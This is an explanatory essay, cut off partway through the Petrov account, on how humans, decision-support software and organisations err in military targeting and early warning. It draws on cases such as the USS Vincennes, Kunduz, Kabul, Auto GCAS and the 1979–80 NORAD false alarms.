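# Human error, machine error and automation bias in military decisions

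## What counts as an error, and who can make one

Armed forces use software to recognise targets, warn of incoming attacks and draft battle plans. Much of this software is decision support, which means it recommends an identification, a target or a plan that a person may accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives examples from three recent wars. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data. Israel used Gospel and Lavender to generate target recommendations in Gaza. The United States used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, in its 2026 war against Iran.

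Supporters and critics of automation in military decisions disagree about whether people, machines, or the two working together get decisions wrong least often. They also use the word "error" for several different things. Much of their vocabulary comes from aviation and medicine, where people have argued about automation for decades.

### One target, from sensor to strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) sets out the steps that American soldiers practise with Maven. They find possible targets, identify them, locate them, filter out any that are not lawful and valid, rank the rest, assign them to units and fire.

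At the start, instruments such as a camera on a drone or a radar on a satellite pick up reflected light or radio waves and turn them into numbers. A lens can fog and a sensor can drift, but the readings measure only brightness, distance or heat, not whether an object is a launcher.

A classifier, an algorithm trained on labelled examples, does the next part by assigning each object in an image to a category. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's computer-vision models label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and each one appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label, often with help from other sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 such sources in 2024.

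If the label stands, a different algorithm recommends how to attack. It ranks the available aircraft or guns, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, and the chain of command approves the request. After the strike, the sensors show whether the launcher is gone. A person has therefore decided at least twice, first what the object is and then whether to hit it.

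Planned campaigns spread these decisions over more offices. Defense One (2026), a trade publication, describes how one staff directorate turns a database of targets into a war plan and another turns the plan into orders for air units. In this process, stored records matter as much as live sensors. During the Iran war, an accidental strike hit a girls' school. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had belonged to the military base next door until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. A flawless camera and classifier could have confirmed that a building stood at those coordinates, but the staff needed to know who now used it. Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. That may well be right, though an outdated record can also mislead a staff that works slowly.

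### Approval, veto and neither

The person in this sequence is the operator, who reads the instruments or recommendations and acts on them. How much depends on the operator varies, which is easiest to see by asking what happens when the operator does nothing. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense policy directive, provides the American names for the possible arrangements.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot. The operator may select a group, but it has to be a particular group, such as a specific flight of enemy aircraft, rather than any aircraft of a given model.

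An operator-supervised autonomous system selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead. These systems are typically used to defend against salvos of missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. The Department exempts them from its special senior review when they protect bases or crewed platforms against attacks of that kind and target equipment, not people. Finally, a system can act alone, selecting and engaging targets after someone activates it, with nobody in a position to intervene. People often call the three arrangements human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

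The categories are less tidy in practice, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely conflate them. This is partly because a weapon's category depends on how its crew uses it as well as on its hardware. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the crew fired the same missile without following those tactics, it would select its own target.

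Maven fits the scheme awkwardly because the directive applies to weapon systems, and a program that recommends targets or drafts plans is not obviously a weapon. In June 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the directive to mission planning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Commanders describe their role as approval. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026). His statement does not specify how much time and information those humans have.

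### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The standard vocabulary for human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. In 1990 he defined an error as any occasion when planned mental or physical activity fails, for reasons other than chance, to produce the result the person intended. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces the passage.

A slip occurs when someone intends the right action but performs the wrong one, as when an operator means to select track 41 on the screen and selects track 14. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. For example, the operator means to check the object against a second sensor before approving the strike, takes a phone call, and never makes the check. Slips come from failures of attention and are visible in what a person does, as *What do family physicians consider an error?* explains, whereas lapses occur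 in memory and can't be seen.

In a mistake, by contrast, the act goes exactly to plan but the plan is wrong. For example, an operator takes a line of farm lorries for a supply column, orders an attack on it, and hits it. Some mistakes come from rules. People like ready-made answers, and "vehicles parked in evenly spaced rows are military" is a decent rule, but it gives the wrong answer at a bus depot. Other mistakes come from faulty or missing knowledge in a situation for which the person has no rule. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* classes deliberately skipping a required check as a violation, not an error.

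These definitions all assume someone who intended something. A classifier has no intention that it could forget or carry out badly, so Reason's terms fit it awkwardly. The Department of Defense uses the word "failure" for a weapon system that loses its intended function or does not perform as designed, and lists possible causes including coding errors, jamming, decoys and human error. This definition does not fully cover a classifier's errors either, because a model that wrongly flags one harmless object in twenty may be working exactly as its makers expected, and those wrong flags would then be errors without being failures.

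### False alarms and misses

It is more useful to sort classifier errors by result. A false alarm is a report of a threat or target where there is none, and a miss is a failure to recognise a real one. People make both kinds of error too, and a slip, a lapse or a mistake can lead to either. A false alarm in which a civilian or friendly soldier is taken for an enemy is usually called a misidentification.

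An imaginary classifier examines 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. It flags 90% of the hostile objects, catching 90 and missing 10, and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless ones, or 45. It therefore classifies 945 objects correctly (90 hostile and 855 harmless), an accuracy of 94.5%. But 45 of the 135 flags the operator sees are wrong, or one in three.

Both figures are correct; they answer different questions. Accuracy is the share of all objects that the classifier gets right, and most objects are harmless and easy to get right in bulk. A program that never flagged anything would score 90% here. What an operator about to approve a strike needs to know is how likely this particular flag is to be wrong. If *b* is the share of objects that are hostile, *h* the share of hostile objects found and *f* the share of harmless objects flagged, then the proportion of wrong flags is

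*f*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*).

With *b* = 0.1, *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this comes to 0.045 ÷ 0.135, or one third. The proportion depends on *b*, which is a property of the battlefield rather than the software. In a district where only 20 objects in 1,000 are hostile, nearly three in four of the same classifier's flags are wrong, although its accuracy is slightly higher.

The makers or users of a classifier can also change its threshold, the confidence score an object must reach before the system flags it. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. For example, the classifier might then find only 70 of the 100 hostile objects but wrongly flag just 1% of the harmless ones.

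| Case (1,000 objects) | Misses | False alarms | Wrong flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile, original threshold | 10 | 45 | 45 of 135 (33%) | 94.5% |
| 100 hostile, stricter threshold | 30 | 9 | 9 of 79 (11%) | 96.1% |
| 20 hostile, original threshold | 2 | 49 | 49 of 67 (73%) | 94.9% |

The stricter setting makes fewer errors in total, 39 against 55, but three times as many misses. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A ship's crew under missile attack may prefer the looser setting, since one miss could sink the ship. The stricter setting looks better for staff choosing buildings to bomb in a city, because each false alarm may lead them to bomb somebody's home.

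### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

If an operator reviews the 135 flags and approves them all, the 45 false alarms become 45 attacks on harmless objects. If the operator looks only at the flags, the 10 misses stay missed. The psychologist Linda Skitka worked on both problems with NASA in the 1990s. In *Automation*, she defines an error of commission as following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. An error of omission happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. Skitka worried that aids meant to remove human error would create new kinds of it, and laboratory experiments confirmed this.

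Such errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how users with this bias watch both the system and the task less closely and, in severe cases, trust the system over contrary evidence.

A wrong outcome does not by itself prove automation bias. An operator who checks a flag against all the available information and still approves a wrong one may just have been unlucky. Bias is harder to judge when the classifier misses something. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that volume nobody can check everything a classifier passes over, so it seems odd to blame a miss on the operator's trust in it.

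Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which a person rejects a machine's advice although it is more reliable than the alternative. In the example, an operator who has seen a few false alarms and begins to dismiss flags on instinct will throw out some of the 90 correct ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that avoiding automation bias does not necessarily lead to aversion. A person can trust advice about as much as its accuracy deserves, which researchers call calibrated reliance.

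Calibration is harder than it sounds because one machine's outputs can deserve different levels of trust. With no other information, the operator in the first case should treat a flag as right two times in three. When the classifier leaves an object unflagged, it is right 855 times out of 865, or nearly 99%. An operator who thinks of the system as "about 95% accurate" overall will trust a flag too much and the absence of a flag slightly too little.

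### Four views of who errs

So far, errors have been attributed to an operator or a machine. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, distinguishes this "person approach", which focuses on forgetfulness or inattention in whoever was closest to the accident, from a "system approach", which focuses on the conditions in which people work. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita likewise trace automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation that writes the procedures and trains the staff.

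There are four competing views on error in military decisions. One is that machines err less because they do not tire, panic or lose concentration. Another is that people err less in the unusual cases where a wrong decision does the most harm. A third is that a person and a machine together err least, provided that each catches the other's mistakes. The fourth is that the organisation errs, since it chooses the software, sets the threshold for flagging and decides how long people have to review each flag.

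## The case that machines make fewer errors

Fear, anger and fatigue contribute to many bad decisions in war, and software experiences none of them. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) summarises the benefits that proponents of military AI promise, which are faster data handling, fewer human errors and less harm to civilians, and then questions those claims.

### Arkin's argument

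Ronald Arkin, who directed the mobile robot laboratory at Georgia Tech, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He was designing software to make armed robots obey the laws of war. He expected such robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and he thought that would be enough to save civilian lives.

Arkin's argument starts with self-preservation. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may die if he waits, so he has a reason to shoot first. A robot has no life to protect and its commander can accept losing it, so it can hold fire until the identification is firmer. This is probably Arkin's best point, because it holds even if the robot sees no better than the soldier. Like a classifier with a stricter threshold, the robot can be set to miss more armed people in return for shooting fewer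 unarmed ones, since a miss may lead only to the loss of a machine. The advantage shrinks if the robot is guarding other people.

Arkin also expected robots to carry instruments that no soldier has, such as radar that sees through walls and sensors that pick up ground vibrations. Before firing, they could combine reports from many distant sources far faster than a person could.

Designers can build machines without anger or fear, which cloud soldiers' judgement and sometimes push them into crimes. They can also design machines to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress ignore or distort information that contradicts what they already believe. A robot in a unit of humans and machines could watch how everyone behaved and report abuses, and soldiers who knew this might behave better.

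For the human side of the comparison, Arkin drew on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. About 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent person, only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report it.

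These figures mostly concern violations, such as kicking a prisoner, rather than errors, such as mistaking a farmer for a fighter. The survey supports the point about anger but doesn't show how often soldiers make such mistakes. Arkin had much less evidence about machines, and he said so. He listed several unsolved problems, including how to build perception that can tell combatants from civilians better than people can. Without it, a robot would kill the wrong people even though it felt no anger.

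### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have run the kind of comparison that Arkin lacked, though not on battlefields. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies that compared expert judgement with a statistical rule in predicting, for example, whether a student would pass a course or a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In all but one of the studies, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

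The rules were simple. A typical one gives each fact in the file a weight, multiplies and adds:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

Here each *x* is a fact, such as age or number of past convictions, and each *w* is its weight, which the statistician calculates from past cases with known outcomes. Much of the advantage seems to come from consistency. The formula always gives the same answer for the same file, while an expert may weigh the same facts differently at different times of day.

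William Grove and four colleagues updated the evidence in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than novices, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

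"Formulas match or beat experts" is a more accurate summary of this finding than "formulas beat experts", which people often use. The record is still impressive for simple arithmetic, and it shows that an expert's confidence and experience are poor evidence that the expert will do better than a rule.

It is less clear how far this evidence applies to war. Statisticians can fit a parole rule's weights to real outcomes because parole boards eventually learn who reoffended, but an air force may never learn who was in a car it struck. Enemies also study the rule a military uses and change their behaviour to defeat it.

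### Two thousand cases of civilian harm

Larry Lewis has spent years studying human errors in military operations at CNA, a non-profit that runs the US Navy's research centre. CNA's analysts began with friendly fire in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reconstructing incidents from investigation reports, digital records from combat systems and press accounts. They then used the same method to study attacks that harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) that CNA had analysed about 2,000 such attacks in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

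Incident records from Afghanistan showed that about half of the cases of civilian harm were misidentifications, in which troops attacked civilians they had mistaken for the enemy. American commanders had assumed that civilian deaths were collateral damage, meaning that troops aimed at a real enemy and also hit people nearby. More precise bombs do not prevent misidentifications, because the troops have chosen the wrong target. Lewis and Ilachinski think the commanders' false assumption explains why attempts to reduce the harm between 2006 and 2008 failed. After commanders changed their guidance in light of the analysis, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year.

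CNA (2018), a paper on human control of autonomous weapons, describes a case in which such a mistake seemed reasonable to the soldiers who made it. In May 2011 American soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The soldiers had come under attack every day for a week, and one of the people seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. Nobody on the ridge wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them all for men. They were girls cutting grass for their animals with sickles, and they were using their headscarves to hold the grass. The American attack killed one girl and wounded four.

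People approved that attack and almost all the others, so Lewis doubts that having a person make the final decision to fire would solve the problem. By the time someone has to make that decision, they are often under threat, rushed and relying on someone else's mistaken report. He thinks making decisions earlier helps more. Staff can study normal civilian life in a valley before anyone fights there, or place snipers in advance so that a unit under fire does not have to call for a bomb.

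Lewis does not advocate removing people. The 2018 paper concludes that human judgement "remains essential" but should run through the whole targeting process. The software Lewis and Ilachinski propose mostly warns people about things they are likely to overlook. It might alert a drone crew when somebody walks into the target area, which crews tend to miss because they zoom in just before firing. Other programs would detect that the car on the screen is not the one the crew was following earlier, identify a red cross on a roof, or compare a fresh image with the one staff used to estimate casualties.

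A later summary, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, sorts the incidents into 12 pathways to harm and concludes that AI could at least partly mitigate all of them. This conclusion is based on the judgement of analysts who know the incidents well, not on a trial. A few such tools exist. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the US Air Force uses a Palantir application with optional AI that searches data for signs of civilians at risk.

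In Lewis's data, drones also had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents of crewed aircraft during one period in Afghanistan, despite their excellent cameras and small, precise weapons. CNA blames the organisation around the drone, which had a complicated chain of command and shared information poorly. In Uruzgan province in 2010, analysts watching a drone's video reported children in a convoy. The drone's crew heard this, but the ground force deciding whether to attack did not, and 23 civilians were killed or wounded.

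### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system, then the most advanced in the world, recorded its measurements, so investigators could compare them with what the crew believed.

The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The missile hit just over seven minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the discrepancy.

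| | Aegis recording at launch | Ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, a military signal linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The false identification probably began when a sailor checked the aircraft's transponder on a separate device but left it set to the airfield's distance after the airliner had moved on. He most likely picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached that signal to Flight 655. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the ship's large display.

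One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The petty officer relaying information about it kept calling out, eventually shouting, that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same reading in front of him but did not check it. He told the inquiry that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to the data.

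By the inquiry's timeline, the crew labelled the airliner a fighter and then disregarded correct altitude data from Aegis. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, an official finding that suits Arkin's argument very well. Accounts of the case sometimes reverse these roles. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) treats it as automation bias and says that Aegis mislabelled the airliner.

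The design of Aegis may have contributed to the error, however. The Navy historian Samuel Cox, in *The Fog of War* (2018), points out that the computer had changed the airliner's track number during the flight and given the old number to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. The captain asked about the old number, so the answer he got was accurate but described the jet. The 1988 inquiry never settled why the crew thought the airliner was descending, though it leaned towards stress as the cause. Cox's explanation would make the error partly a fault of software design. Aegis also could not show live altitude on its large screens. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended fixing this, and noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

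A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had much less sophisticated equipment. Its captain saw an aircraft climbing steadily with no fighter radar switched on, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information.

### Kunduz and Kabul

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. According to US Central Command's 2016 investigation, the aircraft's targeting system first pointed at an empty field, because the gunship had moved far from its usual orbit. The crew then picked a large building nearby, the hospital, which matched the description they had heard over the radio. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the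 crew kept targeting the hospital.

The instruments were wrong at first, but the crew held on to their mistaken belief even after the instruments were correct. The American military also had the hospital's coordinates but failed to use them in time. CNA attributes the misidentification partly to a process that gathers intelligence about threats but very little about civilians.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone struck the car of an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a suicide bomber. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that AI might have helped by raising an alert when people entered the courtyard where the car stood, perhaps with an automatic pause before firing. They also note that the driver reportedly stopped at his aid organisation's premises that day. Analysts routinely recorded visits to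 suspected enemy locations, but had no similar process for visits that suggested a person was harmless.

Crootof sees confirmation bias in both attacks: the operators read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already believed. That fits Arkin's argument well, but a program that searched only for threats would have overlooked what the Kabul analysts overlooked.

### A machine that takes the controls

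F-16 pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or fixed their attention on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, addresses this problem. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the software uses the aircraft's exact position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last instant, then takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override the system.

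In one training flight, a student passed out and his jet dived. The system levelled the wings and began to climb, and he regained consciousness in time to help pull up. In 2001, a test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base lost one of its pilots and a photographer in a jet without the system.

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 F-16s and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher.

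The opposite error is a nuisance activation, in which the system takes the controls when the pilot is in no danger. Combat pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon lose patience with a system that kept interrupting them. That is why the system waits so long to act, and why its requirements, as Air Combat Command summarises them, allow it to intervene only when a crash would otherwise follow. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory count the saves but give no figure for nuisance activations, so readers cannot tell from their figures what share of the interventions was necessary.

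Even so, Auto GCAS is the best military example of a machine that rightly overrules a person. When it pulls an unconscious pilot out of a dive, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. But the task suits a machine unusually well. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and nobody is disguising it. A missed climb kills the pilot, while an unnecessary one usually wastes only a few seconds. By contrast, a weapon that fires on a false alarm does irreversible damage.

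### Would a machine have done better?

Investigating only the decisions that people got wrong can make a machine look more accurate than it is. Suppose that people make 1,000 decisions about whether to fire and get 20 wrong. Investigators reconstruct all 20 and find that a machine would have got 15 right and 5 wrong. Nobody has investigated the 980 decisions that people got right. If the machine would get 30 of those wrong, it would make 35 mistakes in total, which is 15 more than the people made.

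Accident files record only the cases that went wrong. They are good evidence of how people fail, which is mainly what Lewis uses them for, but they cannot show that a machine would fail less often. Meehl and Grove's comparisons are stronger evidence of that because they tested experts and formulas on easy cases as well as on those that produced errors. The US Air Force has since compared software with officers in planning experiments, though drafting a plan is a different task from recognising a target.

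A machine's decision depends on what its designers tell it to do. A program that fired at any unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored warnings would also have shot down Flight 655. Crowe thought that the captain would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label. A program that gave more weight to the steady climb and the civilian transponder signal might have spared the airliner. Designers have to choose those weights beforehand, and they have far fewer real attacks to learn from than a parole board has past cases.

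Machines also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery classified an American F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the firing units to their operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired seconds later, killing the pilot. CNA reasonably counts this as an example of flawed human judgement, since the operator had information that could have exposed the error, but the machine made the first mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to comparing people with AI at all for a related reason, which is that the two produce the outcome together.

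In 2018, Lewis proposed that militaries record how often autonomous weapons hit the wrong people and compare that with the rate for other weapons, as analysts had already done for drones and crewed aircraft. He added that if autonomous weapons had the lower rate, the laws of war might require states to use them, because an attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.

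## The case that human judgement avoids the errors that matter most

Lewis's comparison would count all wrong strikes equally, regardless of their consequences. Many opponents of autonomous weapons object that errors differ too much in severity to be counted this way, since one may kill a farmer and another could start a nuclear war. They argue that people make many errors but also notice when a situation makes no sense. A machine may err less often, but it can assign as much confidence to a wrong answer as to a right one, and it lacks the background knowledge that would expose the mistake.

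### The argument from context

*Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons, describes two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier can recognise a game and a mother's fear, but an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

Better sensors would not help much here, because the gun-shaped objects and the running person are really there. The weapon misinterprets what it detects, while a person can draw on a lifetime of dealing with children and parents to work out what is happening. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has made a similar argument about common sense. The International Committee of the Red Cross is more concerned with timing. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom it will hit, or when or where, and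 so has to judge the attack before seeing the circumstances.

Anthropic, an AI company, made a version of this argument in February 2026. It supplied its Claude models to the American military for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, under contracts that had never covered fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted it to permit any lawful use. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day.

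Amodei was objecting only to the technology of early 2026. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. He gave no error rates for either models or troops, so his statement is the opinion of someone who knows the product well.

The Pentagon did not address reliability in its public answer. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) quotes posts by Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, who accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The next day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk.

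Some invented numbers show why a low error rate might not settle the matter. Suppose that a person makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and each does one unit of harm. A machine makes only 100 errors. Of these, 99 do one unit of harm each, but the last does 10,000. The machine has made a fifth as many errors and done about twenty times as much harm. More generally, if errors of kind *i* have probability *p*ᵢ and cost *c*ᵢ, the expected harm of a decision is

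*H* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*c*ₙ,

and a very small *p* can still dominate the sum if its *c* is large enough. Such errors are also hard to find in advance. A trial of 1,000 decisions would fail to turn up an error that happens once in 10,000 about nine times out of ten.

The example assumes that a person would have caught the serious case, which is the point in dispute. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from nuclear early warning, where people have several times refused to believe computer reports of an attack.

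### A simulated attack, November 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, gathers warnings from radars and from satellites that detect the heat of rocket motors. In 1979 it passed its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

On 9 November 1979 the screens at all three showed a Soviet attack. Documents released by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, put the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had every sign of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

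The display looked realistic because it showed a simulated attack designed to look real. The simulation software, meant for testing NORAD's computers, had somehow crossed into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the familiar story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

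NORAD's screen showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but within a minute officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that their other instruments did not match it. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking the missiles showed nothing. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, described these signs of a false alarm in a memo to President Carter, which is included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

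Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes, but the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. No nuclear-armed bomber had moved. Brown concluded that the system put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes".

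That is fair, but the officers saw through the alarm by comparing one set of instruments with another, not by finding the attack absurd. A program could have made the same comparison if someone had thought to write it. NORAD's main remedy was also technical. It built a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would test software on the live system again, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

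### Twos in place of zeros, June 1980

The next false alarms looked much less like a war. At about 2:25 in the morning on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen went blank, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Meanwhile, a screen at the Pentagon that had been quiet for twelve minutes began to show 200 submarine missiles. Soon afterwards one display, probably the Pentagon's, showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

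In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report for the Senate, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the error to a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The computers that analysed the data were working properly. NORAD's staff could not see the problem because they had no display of what they were sending out.

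Air Force personnel told the Senate's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Their reasons were that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, that the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and that different command posts were seeing different attacks. The second reason is the kind of judgement that Human Rights Watch had in mind. Nobody needed a rule to reject a report that 220 missiles had already landed when no one had noticed an explosion.

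Hart and Goldwater thought the episode showed the system working, because people "correctly evaluated" the false information the machines produced. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, later went through the declassified records minute by minute. He argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), however, that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything".

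Podvig's main evidence is how long everyone took to stand down. NORAD said at 2:28 that its sensors had detected nothing and at 2:40 that the information was false. Yet at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to a level that brought in senior commanders. The senators said he did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds far too generous. The higher alert triggered its own procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Strategic Air Command did not stand down until 2:58.

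Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and succeeded. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages. It kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended. The operators' checklists had no option along the lines of "I don't trust this thing", which Podvig suggests they should have included, and nobody felt free to add one.

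So the operators quickly reached the right belief but, for half an hour, partly acted as though they had not. Their instructions explain some of this. Before June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the crews on *any* indication of an attack, so he could exercise little judgement. New orders issued afterwards told him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's display with the sensors first.

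Starting the engines was at least a small step and easy to reverse. Hart and Goldwater defended it as prudent, because a missile from a submarine could arrive within minutes and destroy bombers on the ground. They also denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. But GAO auditors testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

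### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre near Moscow, had to judge whether the attack was real. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how tense the period was, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO preparing a military exercise. According to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack, and Petrov had less than ten minutes to assess it.

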